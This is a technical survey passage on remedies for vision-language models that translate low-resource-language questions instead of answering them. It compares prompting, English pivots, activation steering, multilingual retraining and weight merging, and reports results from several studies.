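| A push towards Swahili produces an echo | Failure to treat the sentence as a question to answer | Inference; no study has tried this |
| Translations are inaccurate and change with the photograph | Poor understanding of the language | Inference, supported by Aya's results with Telugu words |

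## Fixes that leave the model unchanged

People who cannot retrain a model can still change its input. If the model is open, they can also adjust its internal states while it generates text.

None of the researchers who tested these fixes counted translation-only replies. They measured accuracy, language fidelity or instruction following, so their results suggest which fixes are worth trying but not how well they prevent this failure. To find out, a tester would have to run the same questions with and without each fix and compare the translation-only rates.

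The four cheapest fixes change only the prompt or the start of the reply. The table applies them to the photograph of the baskets.

| Fix | What the model receives with the photograph |
|---|---|
| Ask for an answer | "Jibu swali hili kwa Kiswahili: Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" (Answer this question in Swahili: ...) |
| Give the instruction in English | "Answer this question in Swahili: Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" |
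| Show a worked example | A photograph of two dogs, the question "Kuna mbwa wangapi kwenye picha?" and the answer "Kuna mbwa wawili", followed by the question about the baskets |
| Begin the reply | The question alone, with the reply already started as "Kuna vikapu" |

### Asking for an answer

A developer can tell the model to answer the question by adding a few words to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Users then don't have to write the instruction themselves. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) used this approach with text-only models, which often replied in English to questions in other languages. The instruction was to answer briefly in the language of the question.

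An instruction to answer rather than translate cannot help a model that does not understand the question, and a model that translates the question may translate the instruction too. A strict rule against translating would also fail users who want a translation, so a safer instruction is "Answer the question, and translate only if the user asks."

Instructions about language can also lower accuracy. In *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, on translations of two sets of reasoning questions about images, MathVista and MathVerse. They added "Tumia Kiswahili kufikiri na kujibu" (use Swahili to think and answer) or its equivalent in another language in one condition, and worked examples in another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

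| Prompt | Swahili, MathVista | Swahili, MathVerse | Thai, MathVista | Thai, MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.7 | 16.4 | 51.1 | 32.0 |
| With the language instruction | 10.1 | 17.8 | 53.7 | 43.5 |
| With worked examples | 34.8 | 23.0 | 52.7 | 35.5 |

The instruction helped in Thai but did more harm than good in Swahili. The harm may have come from telling the model to think in Swahili as well as answer in it, so it is probably better to specify only the language of the answer. Language fidelity on MathVista hardly changed, because 94 per cent of replies across the eight languages were already in the right language. The ordinary prompt already told the model to reason and then answer, so the experiment doesn't show how an instruction affects a model that would otherwise receive only a question.

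### Putting the instruction in English

Models often follow English instructions better than instructions in a low-resource language. A developer can therefore write the instruction in English and leave the question in Swahili, for example. The instruction should specify the language of the reply, because English instructions may encourage English answers.

*No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts on text-only multiple-choice questions in ten languages. One prompt gave its instructions in the question's language. Another gave them in English but left the question in its original language. A third told the model in English to translate the question before answering it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

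| Language | Instructions in the same language | English instructions | English instructions, translate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 45.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 |
| Swahili | 75.5 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| Sinhala | 75.3 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Korean | 36.7 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Average of all ten | 75.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 |

Most of the gain came without asking the model to translate, although it may have translated some questions anyway as it reasoned. Asking for a translation produced no further gain in Yoruba.

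Korean accounts for more than half of the average gain. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little Korean, but a longer set of Korean instructions raised its score to 77.6, so the wording of the original instructions probably caused the low score. Excluding Korean, translating first raises the average from 79.7 to 83.7. These results probably come from DeepSeek-V3.1. Their caption names Llama-3.3-70B, but Llama's scores elsewhere in the study are much lower.

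The vision-language models in *M4-RAG* likewise did better in low-resource languages when the instructions were in English.

*MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well text-only models followed checkable instructions, such as a word limit. Writing the entire prompt in English and asking for the reply in another language, such as Zulu, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 31.5 to 52.7 per cent in low-resource languages and from 58.7 to 67.0 per cent in medium-resource ones, but by less than a percentage point in high-resource ones.

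Those gains are probably larger than a typical model's would be. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, and Liu and colleagues chose it for the full experiment partly because it had improved the most in a small trial. A Zulu speaker would also need a translator to write the English prompt, so the result is better evidence for translating the question than for putting English instructions around a question in Zulu.

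### Worked examples and started replies

A worked example in the prompt shows the model that a Swahili question calls for a Swahili answer. The example makes the prompt longer, especially if it includes a second image, and someone has to write a correct question and answer in each language. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) note in *ReCoVeR the Target Language* that examples in the right language somewhat reduce wrong-language replies, but that the need for such data limits their use.

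In Li and colleagues' test, examples more than doubled accuracy on the Swahili MathVista questions, but in Chinese, accuracy fell slightly, from 58.1 to 56.9 per cent. Some of the Swahili gain may come from showing the model how to put its final answer in the required box. A model can also copy the example too closely and report two baskets because the example had two dogs. Changing the number in the example would show whether this is happening.

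If the developer writes the first words of the reply, the model is less likely to translate the question. After "Kuna vikapu" (there are baskets), for example, the natural next word is a number. Supplying the opening words greatly improved the captions of Spravil and colleagues' larger models, which had otherwise used the wrong language. The method adds almost no computation, but the developer needs a model or service that accepts a partly written reply.

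A specific opening can push the model into a mistake. For example, "Kuna vikapu" (There are baskets) can lead it to describe baskets that aren't there, and makes it harder for it to report that no image arrived. A general opening such as "Jibu:" (Answer:) avoids these problems and works for any question, but the model could still follow it with an English translation.

### Translating through English

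In an English pivot, a translation system turns the user's Swahili question into English, the vision-language model answers it using the image, and the system translates the answer back. Because the vision-language model never receives the Swahili question, it has nothing to translate. Each question requires two extra translations, so the user waits longer for an answer.

A mistake in the first translation can change the answer. Suppose a photograph shows two lorries and five hoes, and a user asks in Yoruba how many vehicles there are. *Ọkọ̀* means "vehicle" and *ọkọ́* means "hoe". Only the tone mark on the last vowel distinguishes them, and many people leave out tone marks when they type. The table shows how this invented question is handled with and without tone marks.

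| Step | With tone marks | Without tone marks |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | "Ọkọ̀ mélòó ló wà nínú àwòrán yìí?" | "Ọkọ melo lo wa ninu aworan yii?" |
| English translation | "How many vehicles are there in this picture?" | "How many hoes are there in this picture?" |
| Model's answer | "There are two vehicles." | "There are five hoes." |
| Answer in Yoruba | "Ọkọ̀ méjì ló wà nínú àwòrán yìí." | "Ọkọ́ márùn-ún ló wà nínú àwòrán yìí." |

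The vision-language model counts correctly both times. In the second column, the translation system picks the wrong word, and the user may read the answer as "five vehicles" if they overlook one accent. Translating the English question back into Yoruba might not expose the mistake, because the result differs from the original only in its tone marks.

Similar errors occur in practice. Peter and colleagues found a German test question in which a discount on every second glass had become a discount on each additional glass. A full-price glass costs $5 and a discounted one costs 60 per cent of that, so four glasses should cost $16, but they cost $14 in the German version. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), a text-only model reasoning in English took "two letters to each of them" to mean two letters in total. It got the right answer when it reasoned in the language of the question.

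#### Where the pivot helped

Lahmi and Roger compared an English pivot with three versions of a vision-language model they had trained on French. The pivot beat all three on every test. It scored 68.7 per cent on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, while the best trained version scored 40.8. It scored 13.4 per cent against 8.8 on questions about text in photographs, and 67.0 against 50.0 on yes-or-no questions.

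The pivot did better than the trained versions even though only about 60 per cent of the translations checked were of high quality. But the trained versions were weak baselines, because they had learned from data produced by the same translation system. The comparison also didn't include the original model answering French questions directly, so it doesn't show whether the pivot helped.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) made that comparison with text-only models. Translating claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9 to 50.5 per cent for Romanian and from 24.7 to 64.2 per cent for Greek. The same model scored 80 per cent on the original English. A Qwen model gained only about 8 points in Romanian and 4 in Greek.

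#### Where it did not

Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *VMMU*, found that translating Vietnamese questions into English lowered the accuracy of most of the strong vision-language models they tested. They translated 210 multiple-choice questions from school exams, driving tests and puzzles, all of which required an image, along with the text inside the images. Native speakers checked the translations. The mean accuracy of five commercial models fell from 78.09 to 75.62 per cent. Four of the models answered between 2 and 13 fewer questions correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 4 more.

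The models' ability in the original language probably explains much of the disagreement. Dang and colleagues think their models already understood Vietnamese well enough for translation to do more harm than good. In Wu and colleagues' text-only test, translating first raised scores by 18.8 points in Yoruba and lowered them by 0.7 in Chinese.

Translation quality matters but cannot explain these results by itself. The Vietnamese translations were probably better than the French ones, yet accuracy fell. Translating first raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy by 9.3 points across all of Wu and colleagues' questions, and by 14.2 points in the worst-translated tenth. Many of those poor translations came from low-resource languages, in which the model did badly without translation, and even a rough translation can be easier for a model to use than the original question.

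Specialised terms cause a different problem, because some have no exact English equivalent. Dang and colleagues mention traffic rules, geography and chemical names as examples.

Text inside images makes the pivot even harder. If a map is labelled "Sông Hồng" and the translated question asks about the "Red River", the model has to connect the two names. Translating the label too means editing the image, and about 6 per cent of the automatic edits in VMMU needed correction. Dang and colleagues translated the questions and images together, so their results don't show which translation hurt performance more.

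Keeping the original label in the English question would avoid the mismatch, but translation software may translate the label anyway. When Jayakumar and colleagues translated prompts that contained phrases in another language, their system sometimes translated those phrases too.

If the question is part of the image, transcribing it may help more than translating it. Dang and colleagues gave 11 models the Vietnamese question and options as plain text, with the diagram or photograph as a separate image. Average accuracy rose from 52.9 to 60.9 per cent, and every model improved.

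#### Asking the model to translate for itself

A developer can avoid using a separate translation system by telling the vision-language model to translate the question before answering it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this with older open models in *Language-Specific Layer Matters*. The table shows the models' accuracy, in per cent, on Arabic questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

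| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to think in English | Told to translate, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.6 | 22.2 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.6 | 43.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 36.7 | 23.5 | 38.3 |

Fan and colleagues blame the losses mainly on inaccurate translations. These prompts involve no extra training, unlike methods that teach a model to translate before it answers.

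If a single prompt asks for both a translation and an answer, the model may stop after the translation, which is the failure the prompt was meant to prevent. Asking for the translation and the answer in separate requests avoids this.

### Choosing a prompt case by case

The simplest way to choose is by language, such as direct prompts for Chinese and a pivot for Yoruba. Wu and colleagues instead trained a small classifier to choose for each question. The classifier took the replies to a direct prompt and a translate-first prompt and predicted which was right. They trained it on a tenth of their questions, using only those where exactly one of the two replies was right.

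On the remaining questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 72.5 per cent with direct prompts, 81.7 when it always translated first, and 82.3 with the classifier. Choosing correctly between direct prompts and translation for every question would have given 88.3. The classifier's gain over always translating is small for a method that runs the model twice on every question. It can also choose badly on new kinds of question. On a test of causal reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B scored 93.5 per cent with the classifier and 94.5 when it always translated.

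In an earlier comparison, a prompt that let the model decide whether to translate scored 82.8 per cent on average, lower than the 84.0 per cent for always translating.

If a model translates a question instead of answering it, the developer can reuse the translation, though nobody seems to have tested this. The developer sends the Swahili question directly and checks whether the reply only translates it. If so, the developer sends the English translation back to the model with the photograph. This takes less work than translating every question into English first, because only the questions that come back translated but unanswered need a second request. However, if the translation is wrong, the model will answer the wrong question.

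### Adjusting internal activations

The most involved fix is steering, which adds vectors to the model's internal states, as Hinck and colleagues did. It requires an open model, software that can change those states, and usually parallel text in English and the user's language.

Li and colleagues used 100 reasoning problems to build their vectors. For each problem, they subtracted the model's internal state at the end of its response in another language, such as Swahili, from its state at the end of the English response, then averaged the differences. Adding this average *v* to the internal state *h* moves the model towards its English way of working:

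new state = *h* + *α* × *v*, rescaled to the length of *h*

Here *α* sets the strength of the change. Two layers later, the researchers added another vector to bring the reply back to the user's language. They built this vector from the difference between an instruction to answer in that language and the same instruction for English. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with fidelity averaged across the test languages.

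| Steering | Correct on Swahili MathVista (%) | Language fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 94.1 |
| Towards English only | 35.4 | 30.0 |
| Towards English, then back | 28.6 | 95.5 |

Steering only towards English gave the most correct answers, but most replies were in the wrong language. Adding the second vector restored the right language but lowered accuracy somewhat. Once the vectors were ready, steering added only about 0.4 milliseconds per token in a text-only model of similar size. Vectors from the text-only language backbone also worked, raising the Swahili score to 33.1 per cent, so a developer may not need image data to build them.

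*Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method, MedVL-XLRepE, for questions about medical images. It combines an average shift towards English with finer shifts for features such as the part of the body, which it chooses by comparing each new question with groups of earlier ones. It raised accuracy by an average of 2.38 points across three open vision-language models and seven languages.

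The largest gain was 6.33 points, or 18 more correct answers out of 284, for one model on Bulgarian questions that combined images with clinical text. Wang and colleagues needed half of their questions to build the vectors, and such data may not exist for many low-resource languages. All the questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the gains don't show whether steering would stop a model from translating an open-ended question.

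Steering can also damage the information a model needs for its answer. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) explains that a steering vector may move the model towards the right language but leave the rest of its internal state unlike anything it normally produces. Researchers try to limit this by making smaller changes or changing fewer layers.

Sterz and colleagues designed ReCoVeR to change the language of a reply with less loss of accuracy. For each language, they average a text-only model's internal states over the same set of translated sentences, then subtract the average across all languages. The result should represent the language more than the content of the sentences. An earlier steering method had improved language fidelity but lowered accuracy, while ReCoVeR largely preserved accuracy. ReCoVeR needs only translated sentences, which are easier to find than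 image questions with answers.

Steering the model towards Swahili might only make it repeat the question in Swahili instead of translating it, so the tester should check how often it tries to answer as well as whether it replies in Swahili.

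## Retraining with multilingual data and merging weights

A developer who has a model's weights can retrain it instead of working around its weaknesses with prompts. The options depend on what data exists in the user's language and how much of the model the developer can retrain. Machine translation can produce Basque questions about images, for example, but some languages have only plain text.

The retraining studies described here measured accuracy, language fidelity, or which of two replies a judge preferred. None counted translation-only replies. Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse, because on a test with Swahili reference answers, a model's score can rise just because it has started writing in Swahili, even if its comprehension hasn't improved.

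### With translated image questions

If a model translates Swahili questions about images instead of answering them because its training data included none with answers, the obvious remedy is to add such questions, with Swahili answers, to its visual instruction tuning data. Developers usually produce these examples by machine translation, and they mainly need to know how many to translate.

Arana and colleagues trained eight versions of their Basque model. Four used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the backbone, which was trained mainly on English, and four used Latxa, a copy of that model with extra training in Basque. They trained each backbone on the same 146,000 questions about images, in four mixes with 0, 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the questions in Basque and the rest in English.

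Using Basque for 20 per cent of the training questions, or about 29,000, worked almost as well as using it for all of them. On VQAv2, a test with short written answers, raising the Basque share from 20 to 100 per cent increased accuracy in Basque by only 3 percentage points with the Llama backbone and 2 with Latxa. Training only on Basque sharply reduced accuracy in English. The 80 per cent mix had the best average across both languages and three tests, but the other mixes scored nearly as well.

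The Basque-trained backbone made little difference. Native speakers compared how the best Latxa-based and Llama-based models answered 199 open-ended questions. They preferred the Latxa-based model's reply in 23 per cent of the pairs and the Llama-based model's in 20 per cent, and called 54 per cent a tie. A developer may therefore not need to train the text model on the new language first, at least for a language with as much text as Basque.

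The judges' first criterion was whether a reply was satisfactory and in Basque, so an English translation of the question should have lost to a real answer. If both models had translated the question, however, the result would have been a tie. The other tests are even less useful for detecting this failure. In two of them, the model never wrote a reply, because its answer was taken to be the listed option to which it assigned the highest probability. On VQAv2, a reply counted as correct if it contained any word from the reference answer, so a model could earn a point by repeating the question "Is the ball red or blue?"

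The 0 per cent versions were also trained on some Basque. In the alignment stage, which updated only the connector, 80 per cent of the captions were in Basque for every version. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a model would do in Basque if all its image training had been in English.

#### Dividing the data among many languages

Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Centurio*, tested how to divide a limited training budget among many languages. They trained a small model, with a backbone of 3.8 billion parameters, on 770,000 examples. Examples with text in the image stayed in English. Of the rest, half stayed in English and half were split equally among between 6 and 99 other languages. They added the languages with the most resources first.

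They then asked each version to caption images and checked which language the captions were in. The table shows language fidelity, in per cent, for five tiers of languages, from those with the least data (such as Maori) to those with the most (such as German).

| Languages in training | Tier 1 (least data) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 (most data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
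| English and 6 others | 39.1 | 36.1 | 82.2 | 83.9 | 99.1 |
| English and 52 others | 72.9 | 84.4 | 98.2 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| English and 99 others | 72.9 | 98.2 | 95.4 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

When the training data covered 99 other languages, each had only about 3,100 examples, yet fidelity was above 95 per cent in every tier except the lowest. Fidelity also rose in languages not in the training data. Training on only six high-resource languages raised fidelity in tier 3 from 0.1 to 82.2 per cent. Evidently the model could already write many of those languages but had learned to respond to images in English.

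Accuracy improved much less than the model's ability to reply in the right language. On tasks where the language of the reply does not affect the score, such as multiple-choice questions, training on all 100 languages raised the tier 1 average from 33.0 to 36.1 per cent. The tier 5 average hardly changed, and English fell from 55.7 to 54.6.

The exact share of English mattered little within a wide range. Scores across all tasks peaked in every tier when English made up 25 to 75 per cent of the data. With 90 per cent English, the tier 1 average fell to 15.9, from 19.3 at 50 per cent. With 1 per cent English, the score in English fell to 48.9, from 52.6.

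Translating image captions for an earlier training stage also helped. Adding 1.3 million English captions did not improve tier 1's average, but translating half of them, spread across the other 99 languages, raised the average from 19.3 to 22.8 for tier 1 and from 32.6 to 39.5 for tier 2.

Translating questions is less effective for teaching models to read signs and labels, because the text in the pictures stays in English. Geigle and colleagues therefore generated images of text in each language. About 5,000 images per language quickly improved reading in languages that use the Latin alphabet, but not in those with other scripts.

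#### Checking the training data

Training examples in which the "answer" only repeats or translates the question would teach a model to make the same mistake, and automatic methods can produce such examples. When Lahmi and Roger had a language model translate their data into French, it sometimes answered the questions instead of translating them.

In *Aya Vision*, Dash, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem in the data for their models, which cover 23 languages. They had a language model expand short English answers into fuller ones, then searched for replies that refused or repeated phrases from the prompt. They regenerated these replies and discarded any that still failed. In a second check, another language model found that 3.2 per cent of the rewritten answers contradicted the originals or had other errors.

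They then machine-translated the data and had a language model correct the result. In one Chinese example, the first translation turned a question about a French press, the coffee maker, into one about the French media. Even with these corrections, raising the share of translated data from 35 to 67 per cent of the mix slightly lowered the quality of the model's replies, as scored by a judge model.

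Another approach is to translate only the question and have a vision-language model answer it in the new language, using the image. Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, used this approach for part of a set of 2.8 million examples in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. About 40 per cent of the answers to counting questions had the wrong number, so people corrected them by hand. A developer generating Swahili examples like "Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" should expect to correct counts by hand too.

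Baiamonte and colleagues report that the multilingual data improved three models on non-English tests and also helped in English. All five languages they used have plenty of training data, so a vision-language model would probably write worse answers in a language with less, such as Swahili.

### With text but no image questions

A developer may have questions and answers in a language but no images to go with them. In *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025) mixed this kind of text into visual instruction tuning to try to keep the backbone from losing its other languages while it learned about images in English.

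Their backbone, Salamandra-7B, had already been trained on 35 European languages. They trained it further on several million English image examples, with and without 315,496 text-only examples in 21 languages, and had each version caption images in six of those languages. The table shows the percentage of captions in the right language.

| Language | English image data only | With multilingual text | With text, then merged |
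|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.7 | 88.7 | 94.1 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
| French | 12.2 | 85.7 | 95.5 |
| Dutch | 5.6 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 52.9 | 92.4 |

The last column shows the effect of merging the trained model with its original backbone, a method described below.

These figures include some captions with stray English words. A stricter check lowered them by about 10 points or less in most languages and by about 20 in German and Russian, although it also rejected some good captions.

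The text worked best when the researchers spread it over the last three of the four training stages. When they added it only at the end, fidelity in German was 24.5 per cent. The amount seemed to matter less. With about a quarter as much text, fidelity was 85.0 per cent in German and 91.5 in Russian. As the amount increased, fidelity in Russian fell to 81.9 and then 52.9, before rising to 93.3. The researchers trained only one model for each amount, so some of this variation is probably chance.

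Accuracy on English questions about images barely changed, rising from 74.0 to 75.4 per cent on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and falling from 57.0 to 54.3 per cent on questions about everyday photographs. The captions in other languages also came closer to the reference captions. But a caption gets closer to a German reference just by being in German, so this does not show that the model described the images any better. Pikabea and colleagues did not test accuracy on questions in other languages.

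The text has to include the target language. When the researchers left German out, fidelity in German was only 5.4 per cent, even though the model was still trained on the other languages. This seems to conflict with *Centurio*, where training on a few languages helped many others. The *Centurio* models may have learned a general rule about matching the language of the request because they were trained on image examples in several languages. Multilingual text without images may not be enough to learn that rule. This is only a guess, since the two studies also used different backbones and data.

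Much of the added text consisted of translation exercises, which might teach a model to translate questions it should answer. There is no sign of this in the captions. A reply that translated the request into English would have counted as a failure of language fidelity, so at most 11.3 per cent of the German replies could have been English translations. Models may respond differently to questions, though, so anyone using such data should check for translation-only replies after training.

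Training on text without images can also improve accuracy. Arana and colleagues added 29,000 text-only examples, 80 per cent of them in Basque, to each of their training mixes. This significantly improved Basque accuracy on VQAv2 for the Llama version trained with image questions only in English. It also restored some of the knowledge of Basque culture that the models had lost during image training, but they still scored considerably lower than the original backbones on a text-only trivia test.

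### Merging with the original text model

Image training can weaken a backbone's grasp of languages it used to handle well. Weight merging tries to restore it without more training, by averaging the backbone's weights after image training with its weights before:

W_merged = (1 − *a*) × W_text + *a* × W_multimodal

Here W_text is a weight in the original text model, W_multimodal is the same weight after image training, and *a* is the share taken from the image-trained version. Suppose a weight was 0.50 before image training and 0.80 after it. With *a* = 0.4, the merged weight is

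0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.62

The same calculation applies to every weight in the backbone. The vision encoder and connector have no counterpart in the text model, so they stay as they are. Averaging works only because one model started from the other, so their weights still correspond. Merging does not make the model larger or slower.

Dash and colleagues tried values of *a* from 0.3 to 1 and chose 0.4 for both of their models, which have 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Most of the merged backbone therefore comes from the text model. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the smaller model's replies to image questions with those of Pangea-7B. Improving the training data raised the share of comparisons that their model won from 40.9 to 58.1 per cent, and merging then raised it to 70.0 per cent.

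The size of the gain from merging is a little uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives a score of 51.6 per cent for the unmerged model. In that comparison, merging did better than adding text to the training data, which gave 55.7 per cent when text made up a tenth of the mix and 54.4 per cent when it made up three-tenths.

Merging also preserved more of the model's ability to handle plain text. On open-ended prompts without images, the merged model's win rate was 5.9 per cent lower than its original text model's. The equivalent drop was 16.4 per cent for Pangea-7B and 44.1 per cent for Molmo-7B, another open model.

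The researchers ran the merging comparisons in English and six other widely spoken languages, all better resourced than Swahili. A model can win more comparisons without replying in the right language more often, since a judge can prefer a reply for other reasons.

Pikabea and colleagues measured language fidelity after merging, and it rose in all five languages, but accuracy on AI2D dropped from 75.4 to 57.2 per cent. When asked for German captions, the model used German more often, but the captions' overlap with the reference captions fell from 20.4 to 16.1, so it was describing the images less well. Merging the weights in other proportions or averaging them differently did not avoid the trade-off.

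It is unclear why merging helped one model and damaged the other. Dash and colleagues never changed the vision encoder, while Pikabea and colleagues trained it along with the backbone. Returning the backbone partway to its old weights may have left it poorly matched to the retrained encoder. A value of *a* that suits one model may not suit another, so a developer has to test several.

Merging can restore only what the original text model could do. It is worth trying if that model correctly answers "Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" when given a written description of the photograph, and the failure appeared only after image training. If the text model also translates the question, merging is unlikely to help.

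Small models may be harder to merge because they have less spare capacity. Cohere Labs plans to merge Tiny Aya Vision, which has a backbone of 3.35 billion parameters, trying values of *a* from 0.3 to 0.7. When it published its early results, it had not yet tested this or finished a round of image training with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. The model's poor scores in Sinhala, Kinyarwanda and Oromo therefore predate both fixes.

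### Adding a language to a finished model

Merging with the original text model cannot teach a new language. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VFA*, propose a method that can, called Vision-Free Adaptation. It needs text in the new language, a finished vision-language model and the text model on which its developers built it. The developer trains a copy of the text model on the new text, measures how much each weight changed, and adds that change to the vision-language model:

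W_new = W_multimodal + *s* × (W_language − W_text)

W_language is the weight after training on the new text, and *s* sets how much of the change to add. In the earlier example, the weight went from 0.50 to 0.80 during image training. If training on the new text moves the original weight from 0.50 to 0.45, then with *s* = 1 the merged weight is 0.80 + (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.75. Unlike averaging with the original model, this formula keeps the full change that image training made to the backbone.

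Li and colleagues used 100,000 text examples in 28 languages, including Swahili and Kinyarwanda. They tried three variants of the formula at several strengths and used a separate set of questions to choose the best for each model. The table shows average scores out of 100 on six multilingual image tests. It also shows the results of training the finished vision-language model directly on the same text.

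| Model | Original | Trained directly on text | Vision-Free Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.3 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 34.4 | 37.5 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 34.2 | 30.8 | 40.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.9 | 46.4 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 45.8 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

Direct training on text lowered the average score for four of the five models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 53.5 per cent to zero on MaRVL, where the task is to decide whether a statement about a pair of images is true. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model had almost certainly stopped giving answers that the scoring program could use.

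Some of the gains from Vision-Free Adaptation look like the same effect in reverse. On the Swahili part of MaRVL, Idefics3-8B rose from 25 per cent, far below chance, to 58 per cent, a little above it. The model probably improved more at giving usable answers than at understanding the images. That is encouraging for efforts to raise the attempt rate, but the scores do not show whether the unusable replies were translations, badly formatted answers or something else.

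The caption scores suggest that language fidelity improved too, although Li and colleagues did not measure it. On a measure of overlap with reference captions, LLaVA-Next-8B originally scored 30.4 in English but only 0.9 in French and 1.4 in Swahili, most likely because it was writing those captions in English. After the adaptation, it scored 25.7 in French and 9.6 in Swahili, and its English score hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already scored 9.7 in Swahili, and the adaptation lowered this to 8.6.

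One example shows how misleading such scores can be. Asked for a Swahili caption for a photograph of a man playing a piano, the original model wrote "A man in a white shirt is playing a piano." The adapted model wrote an ungrammatical Swahili sentence meaning roughly "A man can help do their work, such as choosing a piano." The Swahili caption scored about twice as high, although the English one describes the picture far better.

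Apart from this, the side effects were mostly small. Average scores on general image tests changed by between −0.2 and +1.4 points, and average scores on multilingual text tasks rose for all five models. However, Idefics3-8B developed a fault where it often translated a sentence correctly and then kept writing invented text until it reached the length limit.

The method also takes little computing time. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers estimate about 10 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 320 for training on 760,000 image examples. More image data still gives better results. Pangea-7B, which was trained on 6 million image examples, averaged 50.3 on the six tests. Vision-Free Adaptation raised the average of Qwen2-VL-7B, which is built on a closely related text model, from 42.2 to 47.8.

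### Retraining only the early layers

Du and colleagues designed their training method, ANCHOR, to make image vectors meaningful earlier in the backbone. A developer using it needs image descriptions in several languages but retrains only the connector and the first ten layers.

During training, a small extra network compares the image vectors at layer 10 with those that a separate vision model, SigLIP, produces for the same parts of the image. The training minimises

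total loss = ordinary training loss + *w* × anchoring loss

The anchoring loss is the negative of the average cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors. It reaches its minimum of −1 when they point in exactly the same directions, and *w* is its weight.

Du and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 135,000 image descriptions, 15,000 in each of nine languages. To separate the effect of anchoring from that of the extra data, they also trained two versions without anchoring, one using LoRA and one updating the first ten layers. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on three multilingual tests.

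| Test and model size | Original | LoRA | First ten layers, no anchoring | ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xMMMU, 7B | 32.2 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 35.6 |
| xMMMU, 13B | 33.2 | 33.2 | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| MaXM, 7B | 24.7 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 32.4 |
| MaXM, 13B | 25.4 | 32.5 | 32.6 | 36.5 |
| CVQA, 7B | 43.4 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| CVQA, 13B | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.1 | 50.3 |

ANCHOR beat both alternatives in every row and also beat LoRA on two newer model families. English accuracy on xMMMU and MaXM stayed about the same or rose by around 2 points. But much of the improvement on MaXM came from the multilingual data. The 7B model's score in Hindi rose from 17.7 to 37.7 per cent with LoRA alone and to 38.4 with ANCHOR.

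The results were less consistent in languages outside the training data. On CVQA, the 7B model's accuracy in Romanian fell from 51.0 to 37.4 per cent. In Amharic it stayed at about 26 per cent, close to chance.

Du and colleagues measured accuracy, but not language fidelity or how often the model tried to answer. Late-forming image content also poorly explains why a model would translate a question accurately. ANCHOR therefore seems better suited to models that answer wrongly than to models that do not answer.

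### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Data it used | Languages covered | Effect on English and text-only ability | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque image questions | About 29,000 in Basque were enough, after training on Basque captions | Basque and English | English held up if some English data remained; text-only Basque got worse | Accuracy and human preference |
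| *Centurio*'s translated image data | About 3,100 examples per language | 100 | English accuracy fell by about 1 point | Fidelity and accuracy |
| Text added to image training | 315,496 text examples | 21 | English image accuracy changed little | Fidelity and caption overlap |
| Vision-Free Adaptation | 100,000 text examples | 28 | Little change on general image tests; text-only averages rose | Accuracy and caption overlap |
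| Aya Vision's merging step | None beyond the original training | 23, with merging tested in 7 | Recovered much of the lost text-only ability | Preference of a judge model |
| ANCHOR | 15,000 image descriptions per language | 9 | English accuracy stayed level or rose slightly | Accuracy |

The evidence for better language fidelity is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Multilingual training raised fidelity by 70 points or more in most languages where researchers measured it directly. Accuracy rose by only a few points where the language of the reply could not affect the score.

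High fidelity limits how many replies can be English translations. In *Centurio*, training on 100 languages left at most about 2 per cent of tier 2 captions in the wrong language, so no more than that can have been translations of the request into English. However, nearly all the replies before training were probably ordinary English captions, so there may have been few translations to remove. High fidelity also doesn't rule out echoes.

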